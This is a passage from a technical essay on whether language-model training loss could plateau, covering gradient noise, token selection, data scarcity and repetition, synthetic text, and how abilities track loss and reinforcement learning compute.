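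Even in the worst case, 25 million tokens is a small part of a training run. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, 56,000 times as many. But the number of tokens needed rises with the square of the skill's rarity. If only one token in a million were informative, the model would need 25 trillion tokens to reach the same ratio, or 25 million with masking.

In the rare-skill model of Michaud and colleagues, where each skill takes a fixed number of examples to learn, this need for extra examples would halve the exponent for data. With the values used earlier, ten times the data would remove 32% of the reducible loss instead of 54%. The loss would fall much more slowly, but it would still follow a power law.

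### What larger batches can and can't do

Developers average the gradient over a batch of tokens, often a million or more, before each adjustment. In the worst case above, the signal matches the noise after 25 batches of a million tokens. Over many small adjustments, the useful parts add up while the random parts mostly cancel, so the signal doesn't have to stand out in any single batch.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how much a larger batch helps. With the best step size, the loss reduction from one step with a batch of size B is

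largest possible reduction / (1 + B_noise / B)

B_noise is the gradient noise scale. Its simplified form is the total variance of the gradient across examples, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. In the worked example, it is 0.5² / 0.0001², or 25 million tokens.

| Batch size, relative to the noise scale | Progress per step, relative to a noiseless gradient | Progress per token, relative to a very small batch |
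|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 91% | 9% |

A larger batch reduces the number of steps and lets more processors work at the same time, so the run finishes sooner, but it doesn't reduce the minimum number of tokens needed to reach a given loss. The critical batch size is the one at which a run takes twice the minimum number of tokens and twice the minimum number of steps. McCandlish and colleagues predicted that it would roughly equal the noise scale.

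Their derivation assumes that the loss is roughly quadratic near the current parameters. The simplified noise scale also assumes equal curvature in every direction, which they call unrealistic. Across eight tasks, including image recognition, language modelling and the video game Dota 2, the noise scale still predicted the largest useful batch size to within about an order of magnitude.

Noise can produce a real plateau if the developer keeps the training settings fixed. Near the best parameters, gradient noise pushes the model away as fast as the signal pulls it back. For a single parameter with a bowl-shaped loss and small steps, the excess loss is about ησ² / 4B, where η is the learning rate, σ² is the variance of a single token's gradient, and B is the batch size in tokens. More data at the same settings won't reduce this excess, but halving the learning rate or doubling the batch size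 halves it.

In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained the same six transformers with a constant learning rate and with a decaying one, and the final losses fit this picture. Decay lowered the final loss from 3.88 to 3.86 nats in the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters, and from 2.80 to 2.69 in the largest, which has 472 million. Anyone testing for a plateau therefore has to let the learning rate decay first.

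### Does the noise get worse as models improve?

The derivation predicts that the noise scale grows as the loss falls. For the tea-and-coffee context, the loss above the floor is about 2δ², where δ is the small error in the probability. The noise scale is 0.25/δ², so it doubles when the loss above the floor halves. McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale rose during training, and that it was larger for better models mainly because their loss was lower. Kaplan and colleagues later found that the critical batch size for transformer language models rose as a power law as the loss fell.

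Later measurements showed that the loss alone doesn't determine the critical batch size. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) varied model size and training data separately. The critical batch size grew with the amount of data but hardly changed with model size, even though a larger model trained on the same data normally reaches a lower loss.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula from that work, in which the critical batch size is 22.91 × D^0.47 for D training tokens. The critical batch size is then about 390,000 tokens for a run of a billion tokens and 4.1 million for a run of 152 billion. With ten times the data, the batch can be about three times as large, so the run still needs 3.4 times as many steps. By this formula, one effect of noise is that training takes longer, because the steps have to happen one after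 another.

*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured the critical batch size directly during the training of OLMo, a family of open models. In both the 1-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models, it started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off. By starting with small batches and enlarging them as the critical batch size grew, the researchers trained the smaller model to a slightly better loss in 43% fewer steps. If unpredictable tokens were increasingly drowning out the learning signal, we would expect the critical batch size to keep rising late in training, but it did not do so in these models.

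This isn't decisive. The 2024 work compared whole runs of different lengths, while the 2025 work followed the critical size within a run, so the two may be measuring somewhat different things. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the direct measurements also showed that the simplified noise scale can be too low by orders of magnitude and can follow a different trend. When it is too low, averaging over more tokens stays useful for longer than the formula suggests.

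None of these measurements separates the noise caused by unpredictable tokens from the noise caused by the ordinary variety of text. A page of chemistry and a page of poetry produce different gradients even if every word is predictable. The direct measurements in OLMo also don't extend beyond 7 billion parameters, so they can't rule out a much larger noise problem in a frontier model.

### Skills that barely change the average

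Learning a rare skill also barely changes the average loss, and this measurement problem is easy to confuse with noise in training. If the model fully learned the skill in the worked example, and its loss on the informative tokens fell from 2 nats to 0.5, the average loss would fall by only 0.0015 nats, far less than the variation between training runs.

The loss curve could look flat here even though training was working well. Larger batches wouldn't help, because nothing is wrong with the gradient. Measuring the loss separately on the tokens that depend on the skill, or testing the skill itself, would show the progress. When noise does block learning, those measurements stay flat too.

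### Training only on selected tokens

The most direct test of the noise explanation is to mask the unhelpful tokens and see whether the model learns faster. In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) first examined how the loss changes on individual tokens. They continued pretraining TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and tracked the loss on about 320,000 tokens of held-out text.

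| Loss on the token during training | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Low throughout | 51% |
| Fell noticeably | 26% |
| Rose | 12% |
| High throughout | 11% |

Lin and colleagues think the tokens in the last row are probably hard because of inherent randomness. Only about a quarter of the tokens clearly benefited from the training.

High loss alone doesn't show whether a token is random or merely not learned yet. To separate the two, Lin and colleagues first trained a reference model on high-quality text. They then subtracted its loss on each token from the loss of the model in training, and trained only on the tokens with the largest differences. These invented numbers show why the subtraction helps:

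| Token | Loss of the model in training | Loss of the reference model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Unpredictable | 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| Learnable | 3.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

They kept the top 60% of tokens for TinyLlama and the top 70% for Mistral-7B. Compared with ordinary training on all tokens, this raised the average score on nine mathematics tests from 21.6% to 38.1% for TinyLlama and from 55.8% to 66.2% for Mistral-7B. On a broader mixture of 80 billion tokens, TinyLlama's average on 15 tests improved by 6.8%.

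Most of the gain in mathematics probably didn't come from removing noise. The reference model had learned from half a billion tokens of curated mathematical text, some of it written by GPT models, and the tokens it selected were mostly mathematical. The method therefore also steered training towards the subject of the tests. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues trained the reference model on the same web pages as the main model and used it only to filter out noisy tokens. Below are TinyLlama's results on the six tests that both experiments share:

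| Training on the mathematical web pages | Average score |
|---|---|
| All tokens | 21.5% |
| Filtered by the entropy of the reference model's predictions | 23.0% |
| Filtered by the reference model's loss | 23.9% |
| Filtered by both | 24.8% |
| Selected with the curated reference model | 44.1% |

Filtering out noise added at most 3.3 points, about a seventh of the 22.6 points gained with the full method. The filtered models reached their higher scores while learning from 30% to 40% fewer tokens. Removing noisy tokens therefore seems to help, but by far less than in the worst-case calculation.

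Later tests are mixed. *MuCPT* (2025) tried Rho-1's method in continued pretraining on text about music. Accuracy on questions about music rose from 44.4% to 47.6% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 55.0% to 57.0% in one with 7 billion. Giving every token a weight instead of dropping some raised accuracy further, to 52.6% and 61.2%, so the dropped tokens still contained something useful, at least on this text.

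*ESLM* (2025) compared the training compute of several methods against a baseline. Rho-1's method used 12% more compute, and dropping tokens at random used 298% more. ESLM's own method, which concentrates on tokens with a high risk score, such as a high loss, used 16% less. Selecting whole sequences instead of single tokens saved nearly as much, 15%. If unpredictable tokens were the main obstacle, favoring risky tokens should make training slower.

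*Token Cleaning* (2025) found that fine-tuning worked best when it used only about 50% to 70% of the tokens. But fine-tuning data consists of example answers, where some of the text is irrelevant to the task, so this is weak evidence about pretraining on ordinary text.

Rho-1 also found that, over five checkpoints of one training run, lower loss on the selected tokens went with higher scores on two mathematics tests, while lower loss on the other tokens did not. Average loss on well-chosen tokens can therefore track a skill better than average loss on all tokens, although when the reference model is trained on curated data, the choice of tokens already depends on the skill.

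These experiments mostly continued training existing models of at most 7 billion parameters. To show that noise limits scaling, researchers would have to train models of several sizes from scratch, with and without masking, and find that the gap in loss on the same test text grows with scale. Better scores at one size could come from a one-time gain in training efficiency.

### Gradients that oppose one another

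Mircea and colleagues studied a different way tokens can interfere with learning. They trained models with 14 million to 472 million parameters for about 260,000 steps of half a million tokens each. On logarithmic axes, the loss fell along a steep straight line for roughly the first 5,000 steps, then abruptly switched to a much shallower one, a change they call loss deceleration.

| Model | Loss at the break | Exponent before | Exponent after |
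|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 4.05 | 0.17 | 0.013 |
| 472 million parameters | 3.16 | 0.23 | 0.035 |
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | 2.64 | 0.28 | 0.053 |

After the break, training for ten times as many steps lowers the loss by about 3% in the smallest model and 11% in the largest. Larger models reach the break at a lower loss and improve faster afterwards.

The proposed cause is that improving the predictions for some tokens makes the predictions for others worse. Mircea and colleagues call this zero-sum learning and measure it by how much of the change in loss cancels out. For example, the loss might fall by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 nats on three tokens and rise by 0.3 nats on a fourth. The sizes of these changes add up to 0.7 nats, but the net improvement is only 0.1 nats, so 86% of the change cancels out.

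During deceleration, the cancelled share rose from about 50% to 95%, so the remaining share fell from about 50% to 5%. That alone made the improvement ten times smaller. The average size of the changes also shrank, but only by a factor of 1.5.

Unpredictable tokens would cause some of this cancellation. In a context where "tea" and "coffee" are equally likely, any shift towards "tea" raises the loss on every "coffee". But larger models showed less cancellation after the break, and the randomness of the text doesn't depend on model size, so some of the cancellation seems to come from limited capacity. Mircea and colleagues suggest that a network with more parameters has more directions in which it can improve many tokens at once.

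Increasing the batch size from 1 million to 4 million tokens lowered the loss of a model with 144 million parameters but left the amount of cancellation about the same. This makes sense, because a larger batch averages opposing gradients more accurately but doesn't make them less opposed.

However, opposing gradients are weak evidence of a fault in training. At any minimum of the loss, the gradients must add up to zero, so any nonzero gradients cancel, even in a perfect model. Strong opposition could mean that the model is stuck at a poor solution, or just that small changes to its parameters would improve it little.

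The size of the break also depends on how one fits the curve. Mircea and colleagues assumed that the loss could fall to zero. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, if the floor were 1.7 nats, its loss above that floor would fall with an exponent of about 0.21 after the break, four times the fitted value. The Chinchilla formula predicts some slowing within each run, because the model's size is fixed. Loss deceleration during one model's training doesn't mean that the scaling law across models is bending.

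Changing the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into adjustments, had some effect. In the 144-million-parameter model, AdEMAMix raised the exponent after the break from 0.043 to 0.050 and typically reduced the cancellation. With Muon, training reached the break in about 1,600 steps instead of 5,650 but then became unstable.

Mircea and colleagues hope that a method aimed directly at the conflict could improve models without making them larger, but they haven't built one. They measured the cancellation only in models with up to 472 million parameters, because the larger OLMo runs had too few saved checkpoints before the break. Nobody has shown that the conflict would stop a frontier model from improving, or that it would be as strong in a much larger network.

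### Does only part of the loss follow a power law?

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, divide the loss according to how highly the model ranks the correct token. They group the tokens by the number of wrong entries that the model scored above the right one. For each group e, p_e is its share of all tokens, and Q_e is the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave the correct token. C is the sum of all the Q_e, and q_e is Q_e / C. The loss is then exactly

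−Σ p_e log p_e + Σ p_e log(p_e / q_e) − log C

The first term, error-entropy, is small when the correct token nearly always has the same rank, such as first. The second, self-alignment, measures how well the model's probabilities match the frequencies of the ranks. The last term, the confidence log C, is subtracted.

For example, suppose that the correct token comes first 75% of the time, with a typical probability of 0.8, and second 25% of the time, with a typical probability of 0.3. C is then 1.1, and the loss is 0.562 + 0.001 − 0.095 = 0.468 nats.

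Yan and colleagues calculated the three terms for 32 public models with 14 million to 72 billion parameters and fitted a power law to each term. The table gives R² for all the models together.

| Test text | Total loss | Error-entropy | Self-alignment | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Web pages | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

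They conclude that only the error-entropy follows a power law. It makes up almost 90% of the loss in small models and a smaller share in large ones. They think this explains why the decline in total loss seems to slow at large scale.

The evidence for this is weak. Error-entropy fits only slightly better than total loss, and within the Pythia family, total loss fits better on web pages (0.99 against 0.98). The 32 models also come from different developers and use different training data and tokenizers, so their losses per token aren't strictly comparable.

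Yan and colleagues also fitted pure power laws, without a constant. The entropy floor alone would make the total loss seem to slow down relative to such a fit, so the slowdown doesn't need a new explanation. Error-entropy has a floor too, so it can't follow a pure power law to zero either. If one word follows a phrase 60% of the time and another 40%, even a perfect predictor ranks the correct word second 40% of the time, and the error-entropy stays at 0.673 nats.

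Adding a model with 405 billion parameters didn't change the overall trends. But comparing finished models can't show whether the other two terms hinder training. Yan and colleagues propose a training loss that puts less weight on confidence. Training a model with it would test this, but they don't report doing so.

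## Could a shortage of data look like a wall?

A shortage of training text could flatten a language model's loss regardless of its architecture or objective. In the Chinchilla formula, making the model larger shrinks only the parameter term, so with a fixed number of training tokens, D, the loss levels off at E + B/D^β.

Suppose that a developer has 15 trillion tokens, as many as Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024, and repeatedly makes the model ten times larger. The printed Chinchilla constants give these losses:

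| Parameters | Loss with 15 trillion tokens | Loss if tokens grow tenfold too |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.857 | 1.857 |
| 700 billion | 1.812 | 1.772 |
| 7 trillion | 1.791 | 1.731 |
| 70 trillion | 1.782 | 1.710 |
| Unlimited | 1.774 | 1.690 |

Fitting a curve to the middle column would give a floor of 1.774 nats, of which 0.084 come from the shortage of text.

The shortage could raise the loss by much less. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, the increase is only 0.032 nats, because their data term falls faster as data grows. They note that *chinchilla's wild implications*, a popular 2022 blog post about running out of data, relied on the original constants. Using either set here also means extrapolating far beyond the fitted runs. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula predicted losses less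 accurately as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the predicted ones grew.

### How much text is there?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) made Epoch AI's main estimate in *Will we run out of data?* They started from Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion web pages. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. After they allowed for the uncertainty in each number, their central estimate was 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

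They then adjusted for quality and reuse. Only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text seems good enough to train on, but developers can train on it several times. They counted this reuse as making the text worth three to five times as much. The result is an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The third row of the table would require 1,500 trillion tokens.

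The largest training sets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years. Villalobos and colleagues' median date for using up the stock is 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. Developers who train smaller models on more text would use it up sooner, in 2027 with five times the usual number of tokens per parameter and in 2025 with a hundred times.

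An earlier forecast, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of ML data?*, put the stock of high-quality text at only about 10 trillion tokens and projected that it would run out around 2024. The revision came mostly from new findings about training. Carefully filtered web pages worked as well as books and scientific papers, or better, and models could use the same text more than once. The ten analyses in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* between mid-September and mid-November 2026 include no newer estimate.

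The total supply of public text probably hasn't limited most of Anthropic's recent models. According to Sam McCandlish's disclosure, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. A run of that size needs about 18 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, or 58 trillion at ten times that ratio, as in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Good text on a particular subject, or text in most languages, could still be scarce. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) reports that, after filtering, a large public web collection has only about 100 million tokens each of Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian.

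Finding more human text is difficult. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens. Using this text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, and using private messages would seriously violate people's privacy. They also calculate that 10 million people typing for eight hours a day could write 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

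Running out of text wouldn't stop progress immediately. When a developer splits compute optimally between model size and data, the data term makes up about half of the loss above the floor, so enlarging the model alone could still remove about the other half. By the Chinchilla formula, that would match the improvement from using about 50 times the compute with unlimited text. In a similar calculation, Villalobos and colleagues put the limit at up to about 100 times the compute.

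### Training on the same text again

The Chinchilla formula describes training in which the model sees each token once. (In practice, Hoffmann and colleagues did repeat some text. Chinchilla went through Wikipedia 3.4 times.)

Muennighoff and colleagues measured how much models gain from further passes over the same data. They trained more than 400 transformers, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs. In one comparison, two models with 8.7 billion parameters were each trained on about 178 billion tokens. One was trained only on fresh text, and the other made four passes over 44 billion tokens. The second model's final loss was only 0.5% higher.

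They replaced D in the formula with an effective number of tokens,

D′ = U + U R* (1 − e^(−R/R*))

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. The first few repetitions are worth nearly as much as fresh text, but their value fades.

| Passes through the text | Worth in fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 times |
| 4 | 3.7 times |
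| 16 | 10.5 times |
| 40 | 14.9 times |
| Unlimited | 16 times |

Repetition therefore lowers the plateau without removing it. If the formula held for the developer with 15 trillion tokens, endless repetition would bring the plateau down from 1.774 to about 1.729.

Repeating data too many times makes a model overfit. In Muennighoff's experiments, the loss of some models rose partway through training, including those trained for 44 epochs. The formula for D′ can't reproduce this rise. Muennighoff and colleagues expected regularisation (methods that discourage overfitting) to prevent it.

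Later formulas include the harm done by repeating data. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) first treats repeated tokens as fresh, then adds a penalty for overfitting. The model keeps learning from repeated tokens, but each extra epoch does more harm than the one before. The penalty is steeper for larger models and smaller datasets, and doubling the ratio of model size to dataset size more than doubles it.

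Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, puts the limits into one formula:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h / (1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + cN^γ/D^δ

D now counts only unique examples, T counts all examples seen, including repeats, and L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The last term of h grows with model size. With a fixed dataset, the loss therefore falls as the model grows, reaches a minimum and then rises. A developer who tested only sizes near the minimum would see a plateau.

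The same thing happens in networks that don't predict the next token. *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging* (2026) describes networks that classify sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. When they trained on repeated data, their loss eventually levelled off or rose. Once the networks were large enough, making them larger hardly mattered, and extra epochs became steadily less useful compared with more data.

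### Lowering the plateau without new text

In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked how low the loss could go if text were scarce and compute unlimited. They cite estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. To simulate the shortage, they compared several ways of training transformers on only 200 million tokens of web text.

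The standard method was to repeat the text and enlarge the model. Even when the number of epochs and the learning rate were tuned for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss was 3.75 nats, and more compute would not have lowered it without further changes.

The first change was much stronger weight decay, a form of regularisation that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. Parameters then stay large only if the training text keeps reinforcing them. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1, but for the larger models Kim and colleagues found that 3.2 worked best. With weight decay, learning rate and epochs all tuned together, larger models were better again. The loss followed

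L = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is in billions of parameters. The largest model had 140 times as many parameters as Chinchilla's rule would allow for so little text. The exponent is also three times Chinchilla's 0.34, so changing the training recipe altered both how fast the loss fell with model size and where it would level off.

The second change was to train several models of the same size, differing only in their random starting point and the order of the data, and average their output scores. With 300 million parameters per model, the loss fell towards 3.34 as the number of models grew. Three of these models together reached a lower loss than the predicted limit for a single model of any size. Kim and colleagues point to a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) in which most examples contain several clues, each enough to classify them. Each model tends to learn only one of these clues,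 and separately trained models learn different ones.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Standard repetition and enlargement | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, one model of unlimited size | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of models with 300 million parameters | 3.34 |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 |

The first value is the best measured loss, and the others are extrapolations. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text, or about a billion tokens, to reach a loss of 3.17. That estimate depends on limits calculated from other limits, but they achieved much of the saving in practice. The best ensemble they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, matched the standard method given 3.75 times as much text.

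These experiments are good evidence that a plateau caused by scarce data depends on the training recipe. All the models were transformers learning to predict the next token of the same text, yet the estimated plateau fell by 0.58 nats. Someone who had seen only the standard method stall at 3.75 could easily have blamed the architecture or the objective.

An ensemble could be considered a different architecture, but Kim and colleagues tested whether a single model could do as well. They had eight models generate text together, then trained one new model with 300 million parameters on that text and the original tokens. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best model of its size trained in the ordinary way. That was also lower than the 3.43 predicted for a single model of unlimited size trained without the generated text. An ordinary transformer could therefore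 represent the better predictions, but the earlier training hadn't produced them.

It is less clear how much this would help a frontier developer, who has tens of thousands of times as much text. Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves suggest that the saving would persist with more data. The curves for all the methods level off at similar losses, between 1.89 and 1.96, so the better methods save data at each scale without clearly changing the limit. For the developer with 15 trillion tokens, a fivefold saving would lower the plateau from 1.774 to about 1.743. Diffusion models, which also learn more from repeated text, may be another way to save data.

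### Text written by models

Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Whether such synthetic text can relieve a shortage of training data depends on how developers use it.

The best-known danger is model collapse. If each new model trains only on the output of the previous one, information about the original human text gradually disappears, and the output becomes more uniform and less realistic. Rare words can disappear by chance. Suppose a word makes up one token in 1,000, and a simple model that copies word frequencies generates 1,000 tokens. There is a 37% chance that the word never appears. If the next model learns only from those tokens, it gives the word a probability of zero, and no later model can bring it back. After ten such generations, the chance that the word has disappeared is about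 84%.

Keeping the human text in the training data prevents this kind of loss, because the model can always learn the word from it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that letting generated text accumulate alongside real text, instead of replacing it, can avoid collapse. Kim and colleagues caution that those comparisons held neither compute nor data equal.

Their own experiment tests more strictly whether generated text can help. They used one model with 300 million parameters to write new text, then trained a fresh model of the same size on a mixture of real and generated tokens. The new model did much better than the one that wrote the text, and its loss, close to 3.43, was also well below the 3.57 of the best model of that size trained without generated text. The generated text contained no facts from outside the original 200 million tokens, so the improvement must have come from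 better use of those tokens. In theory, training on another model's output works somewhat like combining the two models in an ensemble.

Generated text can add information when something outside the model checks it. A program can run code against tests, and a proof checker can reject a false proof, so the text that passes is more reliable than the model's average output. Villalobos and colleagues found synthetic data most promising in mathematics, programming and games for this reason. They were less sure about ordinary prose, which often has no reliable check.

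For prose, developers increasingly have a model rewrite human-written web pages, perhaps as lists of questions and answers, so most of the content still comes from people. Kim and colleagues cite several studies from 2024 and 2025 that found this helped in pretraining, including DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb*, which used trillions of tokens. Different wordings of the same facts may also be harder to memorise than exact copies.

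However, a rewriting model has usually learned from far more text than the pages it rewrites, and it can pass on some of that knowledge. The new model may then do better because it learned from a stronger one, which wouldn't help a developer whose best model had already used all the available text. To test whether rewriting gets more out of a fixed supply of text, researchers would have to train the rewriting model on that supply alone, as Kim's experiment did with its text-writing model.

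## If the loss flattened, would abilities stop improving?

Abilities would probably keep improving for a while, as they did between GPT-4 and GPT-5. OpenAI's base models became only slightly better at predicting text over that period, but the finished models went from completing tasks that take skilled people minutes to completing tasks that take them hours. Much of that improvement came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. How long it could continue after the loss flattened depends on how closely ability follows loss, and on how much reinforcement learning can improve a model whose base has stopped getting better.

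### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and gave every copy the same 12 tests. Copies with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, mostly showed the same relationship between loss and score.

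On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. The other four were two collections of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval, and a set of school mathematics problems, GSM8K, in English and Chinese. Every model did no better than chance on these four until its loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then its scores began to rise. Other researchers had suggested that all-or-nothing scoring produces such jumps, so Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions with measures that give partial credit, such as the probability the model gave to the right option. They found the same threshold.

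If the loss in these experiments had stalled at 2.3, nobody could have told from the exam scores that a slightly better model would start to pass. Scores can also stay flat while the loss is still falling, so flat scores don't show that pretraining has stopped working.

The match between loss and ability held for one corpus, one tokenizer and one architecture. It could fail if a developer changed the data, because a test depends on only a small part of the text that the average loss covers. Suppose a model must write a 20-token answer exactly, and its loss on those tokens averages 0.1 nats per token. It succeeds with probability e^(−2), or 14%. If the loss on those tokens falls to 0.05 nats, it succeeds 37% of the time, though the average loss over all text hardly changes.

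### Predicting test scores from compute

A team at Apple left the loss out altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted test accuracy Q directly to training compute C with

−log Q = A / C^α

where A and α differ from test to test. (For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the scores so that guessing counts as zero.) Here is the formula with an invented α of 0.3 and a starting accuracy of 1%:

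| Training compute | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 56% |
| 10,000 | 75% |
| 100,000 | 86% |

Each tenfold increase halves −log Q, but accuracy rises most in the middle rows. Someone who saw only the accuracy scores might report a breakthrough after the third row and a plateau after the fifth, although the same law holds throughout.

Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the law to the smaller runs and used it to predict accuracy in runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over 12 tests was 2 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K. They argue that the usual method of predicting loss from compute and then accuracy from loss is less reliable because the errors of the two steps add up.

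This doesn't contradict the thresholds that Du and colleagues found, because Krajewski and colleagues fitted only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. We also can't use the law to predict what would happen at a plateau. Larger training runs normally have a lower loss, so we can't use it to separate the effect of compute from that of loss.

### Thresholds in OpenAI's models

Pachocki makes a claim similar to Du's about much larger models. According to OpenAI's post, fluent conversation appeared with GPT-3.5 at a loss of about 0.99 on the company's code, productive step-by-step reasoning appeared with GPT-4 at about 0.91, and major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared below 0.8. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year, and that it began getting answers to long-standing questions one after another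 once it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76.

Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky says, in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, that no one did predict this.

These thresholds are weaker evidence than Du's. OpenAI changed its post-training along with its base models, so a lower loss may not be the only reason the later models could solve open problems. Pachocki also matched abilities to losses after the abilities appeared, and any new ability can be paired with whatever loss the model had. He does predict further abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but the prediction is loose because he doesn't say which abilities and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them.

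### Better abilities at almost the same loss

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, a 61-fold increase between models released 29 months apart. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Over the same 29 months, the loss of OpenAI's base models, apart from GPT-4.5, fell by only about 0.01.

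GPT-4o and o1 are the clearest example of ability improving without a lower loss. Their base models have the same loss, 0.904, but OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering. The Vanguard USA notes that Pachocki's post lists this as a weakness of the measure, because step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its loss. A model can write out thousands of tokens of working before it answers a question, but it can't do this before each prediction when its loss is measured.

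GPT-4 could already use such working, and reinforcement learning made models much better at it. Typically, the model writes several answers to a problem, and a program checks them, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25. Each attempt's weight in training is its reward minus this average, so training makes the tokens of the right attempts more likely, with a weight of +0.75, and the tokens of the wrong ones less likely, with a weight of −0.25. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero and the problem doesn't change the model.

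This stage used little compute at first. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI increased the compute for this stage more than tenfold from o1 to o3.

A much larger base model would have needed far more compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations for pretraining if it had grown as much as earlier generations. An analyst at Epoch AI estimated that such a run would have occupied around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months.

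Progress on several measures sped up when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted trends to four measures. On three, including METR's time horizon, reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. However, WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. Developers increased reinforcement learning and the length of reasoning within the same few months, so Epoch AI can't say how much each contributed. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly test programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers, so other abilities may not have improved as much.

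In 2026, OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times as fast as before, but METR found no comparable acceleration in a broad index of ability.

### Does reinforcement learning have a ceiling?

Khatri and colleagues made the first large public study of how reinforcement learning scales, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems, repeated over many epochs. They measured the pass rate, the average share of correct attempts, on 1,000 similar problems that they kept out of training. It followed an S-shaped curve:

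R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. A is the asymptote, the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. The table compares three invented recipes that all start at a pass rate of 0.20. The first two have a C_mid of 2,000 GPU-hours and the third has 6,000.

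| GPU-hours | Ceiling 0.60, B = 1 | Ceiling 0.60, B = 2 | Ceiling 0.70, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
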